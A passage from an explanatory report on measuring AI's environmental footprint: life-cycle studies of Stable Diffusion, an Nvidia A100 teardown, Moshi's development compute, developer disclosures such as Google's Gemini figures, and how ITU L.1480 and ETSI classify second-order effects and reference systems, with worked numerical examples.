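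The AI's footprint also depends on what else runs on the server. If the other program moves to another machine, all the idle power and manufacturing are assigned to the AI. Its footprint rises by about 500 kg, although the building's total footprint stays the same. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish attributional LCA, which divides up existing burdens, from consequential LCA, which predicts the effects of introducing a product. The table is attributional, which is why moving the other program changes the AI's share. If the server were already running with room to spare, adding the AI would cause only the emissions from its 100 W of dynamic power, plus overheads. That comes to 315 kg a year, compared with the 818 kg in the table's two server rows.

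### Stable Diffusion as a service

Real assessments follow the same steps, but their inputs are much less certain. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* extends the method of Berthelot and co-authors and covers one year of Stable Diffusion, the image generator, as a free online service, from August 2022 to August 2023. It includes users' devices, the networks, the web server, inference, storage and the training of every model version offered. It excludes the production of the training data, which the researchers found too opaque to assess, and water, for which they lacked reliable data.

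The service had 75 million visits in the year. The researchers assumed that half of them led to a request and that each request returned four images, or 150 million images in all. They estimated total emissions at 463 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 3 g per image. The assumption about requests is a guess, and the figure per image depends heavily on it.

Users' devices and the networks accounted for 45% of the carbon footprint, more than 30% of the primary energy and more than 85% of the depletion of metals and minerals. Most studies of AI cover only the data centre, so they would have missed these impacts. The 85% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers had no good data on GPUs and used a method designed for ordinary processors, which they say underestimates the GPUs' footprint. Only a large correction would overturn the result.

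The researchers point out that a fixed network uses about the same electricity however much data it carries, until traffic grows enough for the operator to expand it. ETSI prescribes allocating this electricity by data volume, which gives the image service a share of it, even though closing the service would save very little electricity.

To estimate the electricity used for training, the researchers repeated a small part of it on one machine with a power meter attached, then scaled up to the original number of steps and machines. For version 1.5 of the model, this gave about 34,000 kWh. They also tested two simpler methods on version 1.1. The first multiplies the training time by the GPUs' thermal design power, the maximum for which the manufacturer rates them. Its estimate was only 6% too high, partly because two errors happened to offset each other: the GPUs drew well below their rated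 power, and the method ignores the rest of the server. The second uses software that reads the computer's internal sensors. Its readings differed from the external meter's by around 20%, and by 25% over the full training run.

### Taking apart an Nvidia A100

Because data on GPUs were poor, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took apart an Nvidia A100, the most widely used GPU for AI training from 2020 to late 2023. They weighed and measured the parts, ground up most of them, dissolved the powder in acid and measured the metals in it. They used the results to calculate 16 categories of environmental impact over the GPU's life cycle, from mining to disposal.

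By their estimate, making one card emits 127.6 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. Air freight and disposal bring the total, excluding electricity, to 141 kg. Luccioni and co-authors, who had no card to take apart, assumed a similar 150 kg in their 2023 assessment of BLOOM, an open language model.

Falk and colleagues next calculated the burden of training two models. BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours in France. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they assumed 57 million GPU-hours in Iowa. The number comes from unofficial sources because OpenAI has not published one. They also assumed that each card lasts three years, runs constantly and draws its full rated power of 400 W. The calculation covers only the GPU cards and the final training run, so it excludes the rest of the server, the network, the cooling, the building and all earlier experiments.

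For BLOOM, Falk and colleagues estimated emissions of 38.9 tonnes from electricity and 5.8 tonnes from hardware. Luccioni and co-authors had reported 24.7 and 3.64 tonnes with the same boundary. The estimates differ mainly because of two assumptions. Falk and colleagues used 90 g per kWh for French electricity, which includes grid losses and imports, while the earlier study used 57 g. They also assumed that the hardware lasts three years instead of six. With the same lifespan and utilisation, the two studies give almost the same hardware emissions per GPU-hour.

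The chemical analysis changed the estimates for other impacts more than the estimate for climate change. Adding the measured metals raised the estimated depletion of metals and minerals by 33%, but the average impact by only 3.9%. Much of the depletion comes from the heatsink, a block that is 98% copper and carries heat away from the chip. The heatsink accounts for 80% of the metal depletion from making the card and 91% of the cancer-related toxicity, but under 4% of the carbon, so a manufacturer that considered only carbon would have no reason to examine it. Most of the carbon comes from the chip and its memory.

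The weakest assumption is how long the GPUs last. If they lasted one year instead of three, cancer-related toxicity would roughly triple. Using a GPU more heavily spreads the manufacturing burden over more hours, but Falk and colleagues note that the heat can also shorten its life, so an analyst shouldn't vary utilization and lifespan independently. Disposal looks minor in the results, but this is hard to trust because the databases cover only legal recycling and disposal. Ligozat and colleagues cite an estimate that formal collection misses about 80% of the world's electronic waste.

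### Moshi and the cost of research

Both of these studies begin with a model that already works. López-Rauhut and colleagues studied the development of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, gave them the logs of 3,534 training runs from nine months of work, along with totals for the text model on which Moshi builds. The study's functional unit is developing and releasing a speech model that responds within 200 milliseconds.

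The whole project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 years of work for a single GPU. The researchers estimated 5 GWh of electricity, 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 19 million litres of water. The final training runs, the ones that produced the released model, accounted for less than 4% of the computing:

| Purpose of the computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned ideas | 71% |
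| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Final training runs | under 4% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a model to measure how much that part contributes. Kyutai ran most of its ablation studies after it had finished the model, largely for the scientific paper, and they used about three times as much computing as the final training. Failed runs were far more common, making up 42% of all runs, but the team usually stopped them early.

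Moshi is probably an extreme case, because Kyutai was a new laboratory building an unusual kind of model from scratch. For the more conventional text model, the final run took 15% of the computing. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare this with 31% for BLOOM, about two thirds for an early set of the open OLMo models and 18% for a later one. Some of the variation must come from how computing is counted, since an established laboratory reuses lessons from earlier projects and it is hard to say how much of those projects' computing to attribute to the new model.

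Even so, a published figure for "training" that covers only the final run could be too low by as little as a third or as much as a factor of 25. ETSI's mapping puts design, development and early trials under production, so a compliant assessment has to include them. In the smart-building example, suppose the developer's 9.2 tonnes had covered only the final run. If that run was 18% of the work, the building's training share would be about 510 kg instead of 92 kg. If it was 4%, the share would be 2,300 kg, more than everything else in the table combined.

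The study excludes data collection and storage, everything after the release, the disposal of the hardware and the water used in manufacturing it. It also leaves out some extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months in an unknown location. Nobody metered the electricity that individual runs used, so the researchers assumed the GPUs drew 95% of their rated power throughout. If the average were 50%, the carbon footprint would be up to 18% lower.

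Location matters far more than any of this. In France, the electricity for the project emitted 213 tonnes. By the researchers' estimate it would have emitted about 2,000 tonnes on the average US grid and 3,200 in Poland. For water the order is different: 18.5 million litres in France, 13.1 million in the United States and 6.9 million in Poland, because nuclear and hydroelectric power consume a lot of water. About 95% of Moshi's water went to generating electricity, and very little to cooling the data centre. (A table in the paper's appendix has the labels for these two uses the wrong way round.)

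### Where making the hardware matters most

The studies of the A100 and Moshi give the following shares for hardware production. Electricity for training accounts for most of the rest. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Impact category | GPT-4, Iowa | BLOOM, France | Moshi, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | about 3% | about 12% | 33% |
| Depletion of metals and minerals | 71% | 85% | 97% |
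| Human toxicity, cancer | 94% | 99.6% | – |
| Freshwater eutrophication | 81% | – | – |
| Ozone depletion | – | 83% | – |

(Eutrophication is the overfeeding of water with nutrients, which makes algae grow and can suffocate fish.)

Hardware production clearly dominates metal depletion and cancer-related toxicity. Falk and colleagues say in their abstract that it dominates six of the 16 impact categories for GPT-4, but in their results they describe its contribution as substantial in only four and give percentages for three, so the exact count is uncertain. The comparison between production and use is incomplete for water. Falk and colleagues attribute 86% of GPT-4's water use to the use stage, but López-Rauhut and colleagues did not estimate water use in manufacturing, which they expect to be considerable because chip factories need large amounts of very pure water.

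Electricity accounts for most of the climate impact in all three cases, but the hardware share varies widely. GPT-4's is small because Iowa's electricity is carbon-intensive. BLOOM and Moshi both used French electricity, yet Moshi's hardware share is almost three times BLOOM's. This is partly because the Moshi study counts whole servers. Each server has 32 memory modules, and manufacturing them emitted nearly as much as manufacturing the GPUs. The studies also make different assumptions about utilisation, which López-Rauhut and colleagues set at 60% and Falk and colleagues at 100%, and about the carbon intensity of French electricity, which they set at 41 g and 90 g per kWh respectively. Using 90 g in the Moshi calculation would reduce its hardware share from 33% to about 18%.

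Estimates for the GPU also vary. Nvidia reported 1,312 kg for a set of eight H100s, the successor to the A100, with a shared board and cooling parts, or 164 kg per GPU. López-Rauhut and colleagues used 270 kg, from a 2026 ADEME report. Switching to Nvidia's figure would lower Moshi's total by about 5%, less than the 11% reduction from assuming that the servers last six years instead of four.

### What developers disclose

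The most detailed figures from a large developer are Google's for its Gemini assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 mL of water, and emitted 0.03 g of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. AI processors used 58% of the energy, and ordinary processors and memory used 24%. The remaining 18% went to idle backup machines and the data centre's overheads. Including these improves on estimates that count only the AI chip.

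The boundary is still narrow. Google counted inference on text prompts and left out training, the networks outside its data centres and users' devices, which made up 45% of the carbon footprint in the Stable Diffusion study. The water figure covers data-centre cooling but not power stations. Fernandez and colleagues cite this difference in scope as one reason published estimates of AI's water use differ by orders of magnitude. At the US average of 2.3 litres per kWh used in the Moshi study, generating 0.24 Wh of electricity would consume another 0.55 mL of water, tripling Google's figure.

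Choosing the median causes another problem, because multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total if a few long prompts use far more than the rest. Mytton also notes that "prompt" has no precise definition.

TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* explains that Google calculated the carbon figure by multiplying the energy by its average carbon intensity for 2024 across all its data centres, so the figure is a poor guide to the emissions from any particular prompt. Dividing 0.03 g by 0.24 Wh gives about 125 g per kWh, a third of the US grid average in the Moshi study. Google's contracts for clean electricity probably explain much of the gap. ETSI prefers such "market-based" figures, which reflect the electricity a company chooses to buy, over "location-based" ones, which use the average for the local grid. The two can differ greatly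 for the same server, so a comparison between companies has to use the same kind throughout.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. According to Google Cloud, the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year and its carbon footprint fell 44-fold. That implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024. Google describes the comparison as a point-in-time analysis, and it is now more than 18 months old. Google's newer environmental report (2026) can't replace an LCA of Gemini, because ETSI specifies that LCA applies to products and that a company needs a different standard for its emissions as an organisation.

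In October 2026 Berget AI, a smaller Swedish provider, released a method for calculating the emissions of each request separately. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives location-based figures for a typical request to Kimi K3, an open model, on identical hardware: about 0.4 g of carbon dioxide in Sweden, 2.5 g in Germany and 3.2 g in Texas. These are much higher than Google's 0.03 g, but this doesn't show that Kimi K3 is less efficient than Gemini, because the requests may differ greatly in length and the two companies account for electricity differently. The comparison between countries is more useful, since only the grid changes, though Berget AI has an interest in publishing it because it sells computing in Sweden.

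Other developers disclose less. The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of two of its language models in 2025, but López-Rauhut and colleagues found no clear mention of research and development in it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither greenhouse gas data nor sustainability reports, according to ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). In *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) also complain that the laboratories disclose little, and they make their own estimates of language models' energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

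In September 2026, the consultancy Sustainable AI Group launched another set of outside estimates, called CLEER. The group's researchers measured the energy use of open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. They then inferred each closed model's energy use from the open models most similar to it in observed performance. The boundary in the *CLEER Dashboard* is wider than Google's in one respect, because it includes data centre construction as well as hardware manufacture. It doesn't list training, and water figures are still to come.

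The matching may fail for a developer with unusual chips or software, which an outsider can't check. The assumed source of electricity could matter even more. By default, the dashboard assumes that the data centre burns gas on site and emits 640 g per kWh, about five times the rate implied by Google's figures. Users can change this setting, but if they don't, they will get a much higher carbon estimate for the same energy use.

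## Second-order impacts: what changes in the application that uses the AI

In the worked example, the smart building's AI emits about 1,200 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The owner accepts these emissions because the boiler should burn less gas, and that reduction is a second-order impact.

Recommendation L.1480 defines a second-order effect as the indirect impact of using digital technology, including "changes of environmental load due to the use of ICTs", which could be positive or negative. The European industry association AIOTI reproduces this wording from the latest revision in its report *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025).

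Orange, the French telecoms operator whose staff helped to draft L.1480, points out that first-order effects always add emissions, because the equipment has to be made and powered. If AI lowers a building's emissions, the reduction has to come from what the AI changes outside that equipment.

### Optimisation and substitution

According to Ligozat and colleagues, AI can either optimise an existing system or substitute for it. The smart building is an optimisation, since the boiler and radiators stay in place and run for fewer hours. A video call that replaces a flight is a substitution.

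Canet (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the use of ICT solutions on GHG emissions*, sorts common digital products in this way. Building energy management, route planning and precision agriculture count as optimisation, while virtual meetings and remote work count as substitution. Shared transport can be either or both. Forest protection is neither, and Canet describes its mechanism as "providing information and managing data". A model that spots illegal logging in satellite images affects the forest only if someone acts on its warnings, so an analyst has to study how rangers respond as well as the model itself.

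The two mechanisms are hard to measure for different reasons. Optimisation usually makes a small change to a large quantity. If the AI cuts heating by 5% and a mild winter cuts it by 10%, an analyst can't work out the AI's contribution from the gas bill alone. With substitution, it is hard to know whether the old activity stopped. A video call saves a flight only if someone would otherwise have flown, so ETSI asks analysts to specify whether an AI application replaces an existing digital service or creates a new use.

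Substitution can also be partial. In ETSI's example, an AI system does the first reading of a medical X-ray, which a specialist used to do, and a second specialist still checks the result. The AI replaces one of two human readings, so an assessment should credit it with only that one.

One product can have several second-order effects. AIOTI describes sensors that monitor the bolts on wind turbines, which technicians otherwise check by travelling to the site and stopping the turbine. The sensors reduce this travel and let the turbine generate for longer, so the grid needs less electricity from other sources. The carbon saving from the extra electricity depends on those sources and would be small in a country whose grid is already low-carbon.

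### Applications that add to the burden

An analyst can't assume that second-order effects are beneficial. Suppose that making and running a self-driving car's sensors and computers emits 80 kg a year, smoother driving saves 120 kg, and air resistance from the laser sensor on the roof adds 50 kg. The second-order effect is a saving of 70 kg, which is less than the 80 kg from the equipment, so net emissions rise by 10 kg a year. An analyst who left out the air resistance would report a net saving of 40 kg.

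Ligozat and colleagues conclude that nobody can say in advance whether using AI will increase or decrease an application's environmental impact, and that the answer may differ between impact categories. For example, a car that uses AI could emit less carbon but deplete more metals.

Drag is also hard to classify under these definitions. L.1480 defines first-order effects as those associated with the "physical existence" of a digital product, and the sensor slows the car even when it is switched off, so drag could be first-order. Ligozat and colleagues treat it as a change in the application, presumably because the car's motor, not the electronics, consumes the extra energy. Their choice seems better because an analyst would find the effect by measuring the car's energy use, but it matters more that drag is counted only once.

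In other cases, the AI works as its users intend, but the activity it supports harms the environment. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate about AI and the environment concentrates on the footprint of the equipment and on helpful applications, and neglects harmful ones. AI can make oil companies, deep-sea miners and advertisers more efficient, just as it can wind farms. According to an industry analysis cited in the paper, AI and digitalisation can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. That figure covers digital technology in general, and it measures cost rather than any resulting rise in emissions.

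Kunkel and colleagues class the use of AI in a polluting sector as a second-order harm, and extra demand caused by lower prices as third-order. The oil example is harder to divide between these categories. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company produces a million barrels a year, and that each barrel emits 50 kg when produced and 430 kg when burned. AI lowers the production emissions to 45 kg a barrel, and because production is cheaper, the company increases its output by 10%.

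| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per barrel | 480 kg | 475 kg |
| Barrels per year | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Total emissions | 480,000 tonnes | 522,500 tonnes |

If the functional unit is one barrel, the second-order effect is a small improvement. The harm comes from the extra barrels produced because of the lower cost, so most of it seems to be third-order in Kunkel and colleagues' scheme. An assessment that fixes the amount of oil and stops at second-order effects could therefore describe AI for oil production as good for the climate. A unit such as "operating the company for one year" would include the extra barrels in the comparison. The worldwide increase would be smaller than 42,500 tonnes if other producers cut back in response.

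Advertising causes the same difficulty. Kunkel and colleagues mention personalised advertising among the damaging applications of AI, and targeted marketing among the system-wide effects because it leads people to consume more. Both descriptions are reasonable, since selling more goods is the direct purpose of the advertisement and also a change in consumption.

Harmful applications matter most when a company adds up the effects of everything it sells. A supplier whose customers include wind farms and oil companies can report a large total benefit by assessing only the wind farms. Orange raises this concern about a well-known 2015 industry claim that digital technology could save about ten tonnes of emissions elsewhere for each tonne it emits. ETSI requires analysts to justify their choice of observations and show that they haven't cherry-picked.

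### Two meanings of "use"

Much of the confusion between first- and second-order effects comes from the word "use", which ETSI and ITU define in two ways in their AI guidelines.

In an ordinary LCA, using an AI system means running it, so the resulting burdens are first-order effects. In L.1480, use means what people do with the AI, so the analyst looks for changes in the user's own processes, which are second- or higher-order effects. In the smart building, an ordinary LCA would count the thermostats' electricity as part of the use of the AI, while L.1480 would look at changes in the boiler's gas consumption.

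A phrase such as "emissions from the use of AI" could refer to running the model or to what people do with its output. Google's figures for Gemini cover only the first. They include the electricity used to answer a prompt, but not the effects of the answer, such as a car journey avoided or added. A study can therefore report its "use stage" in full without including any second-order effects.

### The six steps of L.1480

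AIOTI's summary of L.1480 divides an assessment into six steps. For the smart building, they would work as follows:

1. **Define the goal.** The analyst states what the assessment is for and chooses one of three depths, which differ mainly in how thoroughly they treat higher-order effects.
2. **Set the scope.** The analyst describes the AI and its main expected effect, the functional unit and the building without the AI. The analyst also decides whether to take the perspective of the building's owner or of the AI's supplier. A consequence tree, a diagram that traces the effects of using the AI and sorts them by order, then helps the analyst to choose which effects to quantify and where to put the system boundaries.
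3. **Model, collect data and calculate.** The analyst estimates the burden of the equipment, the change in heating and the net result, and then turns to higher-order effects.
4. **Interpret the results.** This includes checking the method and the quality of the data, and testing how far the answer depends on uncertain assumptions.
5. **Report.**
6. **Arrange a critical review.** Orange says that a company should publicise results only after a third party has reviewed them, and only from the deepest kind of assessment.

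The first four steps resemble the four phases of any LCA, and the main addition is the consequence tree. An engineer can list a thermostat's parts from its design, but can't tell from the design whether residents will override the thermostat, open a window or buy an electric heater for the spare room. Learning this requires observing people, so ETSI wants the analyst to choose a use narrow enough to observe.

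In the third step, the analyst has to separate uses that modify an existing activity from rebound uses. If a firm makes 100 video calls and only 30 replace a journey, the saving comes from those 30, but the equipment has to handle all 100.

The analyst also has to combine the effects of digital products that act on the same emissions. Suppose smart thermostats and automatic blinds would each save 20% of a building's heating on their own. If the blinds save 20% of the heating that remains after the thermostats are installed, the two together save 36%. Separate assessments by the two suppliers would add up to 40%, and with more products the total could exceed 100% of the building's heating.

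The 2025 revision added a formula for the calculation and two worked examples, one on remote working and one on the wind turbine bolts. Neither example is specifically about AI.

### A consequence tree for programmers who use AI

ETSI and ITU do give an AI example in the annex to their AI guidelines. It is a consequence tree for a company whose programmers use AI to write code. The tree has no numbers. ETSI describes each effect neutrally, as a change that could go either way, and leaves the analyst to observe its direction and size. A selection of the effects follows, with ETSI's classification:

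| Order | Effect |
|---|---|
| First | The programmers' share of the AI system's life cycle |
| First | Changes to the programmers' own computers and local network |
| First | Data-centre use for coding with AI |
| Second | Changes in web searches and in questions on programmers' forums |
| Second | Changes in how long the finished code takes to run |
| Second | Some programmers return to coding without AI |
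| Higher | Programmers use AI tools other than the company's |
| Higher | The company offers new products that AI coding made possible |
| Higher | The company gains or loses money |

It makes sense to class the changes to the programmers' computers as first-order impacts, because if the company buys more powerful machines to run the AI, manufacturing them is part of the equipment's environmental burden.

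The other two first-order entries seem to overlap. Under ETSI's mapping, the life cycle of an AI system includes inference, which takes place in a data centre. Adding the programmers' data-centre use to their share of the whole life cycle would therefore count the electricity used for inference twice. ETSI says in a note that the life-cycle entry stands for impacts that don't depend on what users do, which suggests that the data-centre entry is meant to cover inference. But the life-cycle entry also refers to the clauses that include inference. The safest course is to put inference under one heading and state which one.

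The second-order entry on web searches conflicts with another of ETSI's standards. A programmer who asks an AI a question might not search the web, so a search company's servers do less work, which looks like substitution. But the final draft of ETSI's general LCA standard for digital products (ETSI, 2024) requires analysts to class the change as a reduction in first-order effects when one digital product reduces the emissions of another. It says that L.1480 doesn't apply, because L.1480 concerns other sectors and a saving on a search engine's servers stays within the digital sector.

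The same rule would reclassify the running time of the finished code, and probably the visits to forums and online documentation, so a large part of ETSI's second-order branch would not count as second-order under ETSI's own rule. The AI guidelines still allow a search engine, or even an earlier AI system, as the baseline for a second-order comparison. Their approach is more practical, because a programmer's employer wants to know what changed after the AI arrived and has little reason to care which sector the change belongs to. The general standard's rule makes more sense for someone adding up the footprint of the whole digital sector.

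ETSI classes programmers' return to coding without AI as a second-order effect and their move to a different AI tool as a higher-order effect. These classifications are hard to reconcile, because in both cases programmers have tried the company's AI and changed their habits. L.1480's definition associates higher-order effects with changes in consumption patterns and lifestyles, so both would fit better in the higher-order group.

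New products are a more convincing higher-order effect. ETSI's examples include autonomous vehicles that can travel in hostile environments and high-definition 3D video generated in real time. The AI only helps to write the code, and any emissions from the vehicles depend on later decisions by the company and its customers. These effects could easily be larger than everything else in the tree, but ETSI covers what customers do with the code in a single entry because the effects depend on the industry.

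The order of an effect also depends on whose use of AI the analyst is studying. Suppose the programmers use AI to write the software for the smart building. The saving on heating is a second-order effect in an assessment of the building, but a higher-order effect in an assessment of the programmers, because it is several steps away from the AI that helped to write the code. Both assessments can be correct, but anyone who adds their results will count the saving twice.

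ETSI's tree has a fourth group for consequences other than greenhouse gas emissions, such as programmers gradually becoming less skilled at coding without AI. The analyst should record these effects, although they aren't part of the emissions calculation.

### Why the labels conflict

Analysts who agree on what the AI changes may still mean different things by "second-order". Suppose that, over its life, a smart washing machine needs electronics and computing that emit 40 kg, and the AI cuts emissions from heating water by 100 kg compared with an ordinary machine. The sources disagree about what to call the net change of −60 kg.

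In their text, Ligozat and colleagues describe the difference between the LCAs of the application with and without AI as a combination of first- and second-order effects, but in the caption to their overview figure they define the whole difference as second-order impacts. The −60 kg is therefore a combined result under the text's definition and a second-order impact under the caption's.

L.1480 calls the combined result the "net second order effect". ITU (2022), in its summary of the first edition, defines this as what remains after accounting for first-order emissions. Bergmark (2023), in *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480*, gives the same definition and separately defines the plain second-order effect. ITU (2025) keeps the term in its summary of the revised edition but omits the explanation, so a reader who starts there could easily miss the importance of "net".

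The ETSI and ITU guidelines on AI put the comparison between a smart washing machine and an ordinary one under a heading about assessing first-order effects, even though the comparison covers the whole machine. But according to ETSI's general standard, the purpose of comparing a digital product with a non-digital one is to understand the second-order effects.

| Source | Label for the −100 kg | Label for the −60 kg |
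|---|---|---|
| Ligozat and colleagues, text | Second-order | First- and second-order combined |
| Ligozat and colleagues, caption | No separate label | Second-order |
| L.1480 | Second-order | Net second-order |
| ETSI and ITU's AI guidelines, appliance comparison | No separate label | Under "first order effects" |

The heading in the AI guidelines may follow from ETSI's description of second-order effects as consequences for the user's "third-party processes". A smart washing machine heats its own water, so the saving takes place inside the product, and one could treat the whole comparison as part of the product's footprint. But then whether a saving counts as first-order or second-order depends on how the manufacturer packages the AI. A smart thermostat that makes a separate boiler burn less gas has a second-order effect, but if the manufacturer builds the same AI into the boiler, the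 same saving appears in a comparison of first-order effects.

These differences can cause errors in both directions. With the washing machine's figures:

- An analyst who reads that the second-order effect is −60 kg might add the 40 kg for the electronics again and report −20 kg.
- An analyst who takes −100 kg for the final answer leaves the AI's own burden out.
- Someone who adds −60 kg from a "first-order" comparison to −100 kg from an L.1480 assessment gets −160 kg, which counts the saving on hot water twice.
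- If one team counts only the electronics, and another leaves out the hot water because the guidelines deal with appliances under first-order effects, the saving disappears and the total is +40 kg.

The boundary between second- and higher-order effects can also change the result of a study that stops at second-order effects. Canet gives figures for a site where Orange expanded remote working from 35% to 80% of staff. Less travel saved 182.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Videoconferencing added 2.1 tonnes, continued commuting and new daily trips added 55.9, and heating people's homes added 13.9, leaving a net saving of 111 tonnes. The heating is arguably a direct consequence of working from home, but it is also a change in how people live. If an analyst counts it as second-order and the extra trips as higher-order, the second-order saving is 169 tonnes before subtracting the videoconferencing.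 If the heating is higher-order as well, the saving is 182.9 tonnes. The net saving across all effects is the same either way.

An assessor can prevent most of these errors by reporting the equipment's burden and the change in the rest of the application separately, listing the processes in each, and then giving the total. Here, second-order impacts exclude the AI's own burden, as in the text of Ligozat and colleagues, and the net effect includes it. The assessor also has to explain what positive and negative numbers mean. Here, a net effect of −60 kg means the burden falls, but Ligozat and colleagues also discuss an equation in which a positive number is a benefit, and the phrase "positive or negative" in L.1480 could mean "good or bad" or "more or less".

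## The reference system without AI

The claim that a smart washing machine emits 60 kg less than an ordinary one depends on which machine counts as ordinary. It could be the old machine that the household is throwing away, or the most efficient machine in the shop without AI. Comparing with the old machine will usually overstate the benefit of the AI, because new machines tend to use less hot water than old ones whether or not they contain AI.

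The reference system is a counterfactual, the same application without the AI. Once a building's owner has installed AI, nobody can measure how much gas the building would have burned that winter without it, so the analyst has to estimate the amount and justify the estimate. CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals*, a news item about a newer ITU standard, describes the same approach, in which analysts compare the deployed technology with a hypothetical baseline because the technology's effects depend on behaviour and are hard to measure directly.

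An experiment comes closest to observing the counterfactual. The owner of 40 similar flats could switch the AI on in 20, chosen at random, and the other 20 would show how the weather and the price of gas affected heating that year. But a company usually changes its software for everyone at once, so most analysts have to rely on records, interviews and assumptions.

### What the standards require

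L.1801 and ETSI's equivalent AI guidelines require the analyst to assess the AI system and the reference system for the same functional unit. The analyst must also use equivalent performance, system boundaries, data quality, allocation and cut-off rules for both, and report any differences.

ETSI's general standard for digital products is confusing about system boundaries, since one clause calls for the same boundaries and another calls for two different ones. The sensible reading is that the same rule should decide what to include in each system, so equivalent boundaries can contain different things. An analyst who counts the manufacture of the servers behind a video call should also count the manufacture of the cars that people would have driven to the meeting. The standard generally leaves out transport infrastructure, on the assumption that it exists anyway.

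Data quality matters because errors in the data for the AI system and the reference system may not cancel out. If the analyst meters the gas used in a smart building but takes the reference figure from a boiler manufacturer's brochure, the difference partly reflects how much the brochure overstates the boiler's efficiency. According to ETSI's general standard, real-world data on the use stage are usually the hardest to collect for a comparison. Where data are missing, the analyst can use scenarios and test how much the result depends on them. The standard also says that the two systems should "mimic each other as far as possible", but notes that a video conference isn't the same experience as a meeting in person.

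For second-order effects, ETSI's AI guidelines also require the reference to be credible and up to date. If the reference is a past situation, it must have been actually observed for that user before they started using the AI, so the assessment has to begin before then. A firm that hires an analyst two years later may still have its fuel bills, but it probably won't have a record of how its staff worked.

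The analyst must also specify the user's sector. The rule against cherry-picking prevents a supplier with 50 customers from choosing the one whose building loses the most heat as its reference. Orange adds that the two scenarios should cover the same period. A past situation meets this condition only if the analyst adjusts it for later changes.

### Four possible references

None of these rules settles which reference to use. There are at least four candidates, and each answers a different question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery company starts planning its routes with AI and uses 86,000 litres of diesel in the following year:

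| Reference | Diesel | Apparent saving | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past: last year's vans and routes | 100,000 L | 14,000 L | How much has changed since the AI arrived? |
| The past projected forward: this year's more efficient vans, routes planned as before | 95,000 L | 9,000 L | How much of the change is due to the AI? |
| The best alternative without AI: ordinary route-planning software | 90,000 L | 4,000 L | Does the job need AI? |
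| An earlier AI | 87,000 L | 1,000 L | Is the new version better than the old one? |

All four savings are correct, but a supplier will prefer to advertise the first. The choice of reference system can reverse the sign of the result, as it does for the smart building once the analyst subtracts the AI's own burden.

The past is the easiest reference to document. In the study of remote working at Orange that Canet presents, the reference is 2020. By 2022, the share of staff who worked from home had more than doubled, and they did so two days a week instead of 1.5, so the average number of remote days per employee roughly tripled. The pandemic changed office habits everywhere in those years, so some of the increase would probably have happened whatever Orange did.

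A projection removes this kind of error but depends on a forecast. For its study of sensors on wind-turbine bolts, AIOTI projected how a turbine without sensors would perform over 25 years, relying partly on interviews with a software supplier and two people who run or maintain wind farms. It assumed that an onshore turbine's output would fall from 25% of its theoretical maximum to 20% as it aged, and that French electricity would become cleaner. The second assumption can greatly change the estimated saving. Suppose the sensors allow a turbine to supply an extra 10 MWh a year, and the electricity this displaces emits 50 kg per MWh at first, falling steadily to 10 kg by the end. The saving over 25 years is then 7.5 tonnes, whereas keeping the figure at 50 kg would give 12.5 tonnes.

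The best alternative without AI is a useful reference when AI is introduced alongside other improvements. AIOTI's preliminary study of electric ferries in Norway uses diesel backup generators as the reference. The new system replaces or supplements them with batteries, local wind and solar power, and software that forecasts power cuts and allocates electricity. Much of the diesel saving would presumably come from the batteries even with a simple controller. To isolate the effect of forecasting, an analyst would have to compare the new system with the same batteries and a controller that doesn't forecast.

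*Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), written for companies that want to publish such savings, instead uses the most likely alternative, which could be any of the four. If the delivery company would never have bought ordinary route-planning software, a comparison with that software doesn't show what the company's decision changed, although it is still useful to another company deciding what to buy.

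If the reference is an earlier AI, as when a user moves from non-generative to generative AI, the assessment may never compare the new system with using no AI. If a firm's first AI raised its emissions by 100 kg a year and its second reduced that increase to 70 kg, the firm can truthfully report a saving of 30 kg a year, although it emits 70 kg a year more than it did before it used AI.

### When nobody did the task before

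Ligozat and colleagues propose a method for assessing second-order effects that assumes every AI application has a counterpart without AI. Plociennik and colleagues object that this assumption may be hard to satisfy in some cases, because AI enables new applications and creates new demand. For example, people write text with ChatGPT or generate images with Dall-E, a use of technology that they say "simply was not possible before".

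People wrote letters and commissioned illustrations long before 2022, so both functions have counterparts even though the technology doesn't. The objection applies better to the quantity of output, which is new. Someone who generates 40 pictures for a birthday invitation would not have commissioned 40 illustrations, so the reference for most of those pictures is no picture.

An analyst can handle this by weighting the alternatives. If a share $p_i$ of the uses would otherwise have taken a form with burden $R_i$, the reference burden per use is

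$$R = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

where one of the alternatives can be to do nothing.

Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 AI images in a year. Staff make five attempts at each one, and each attempt emits 3 g (the figure from the Stable Diffusion study), so the AI's emissions total 15 kg. Suppose also that an illustrator's computer and studio would emit 500 g per picture and a stock photograph 1 g.

| Assumption about the 1,000 images | Reference | Net effect |
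|---|---|---|
| All replace an illustrator's work | 500 kg | −485 kg |
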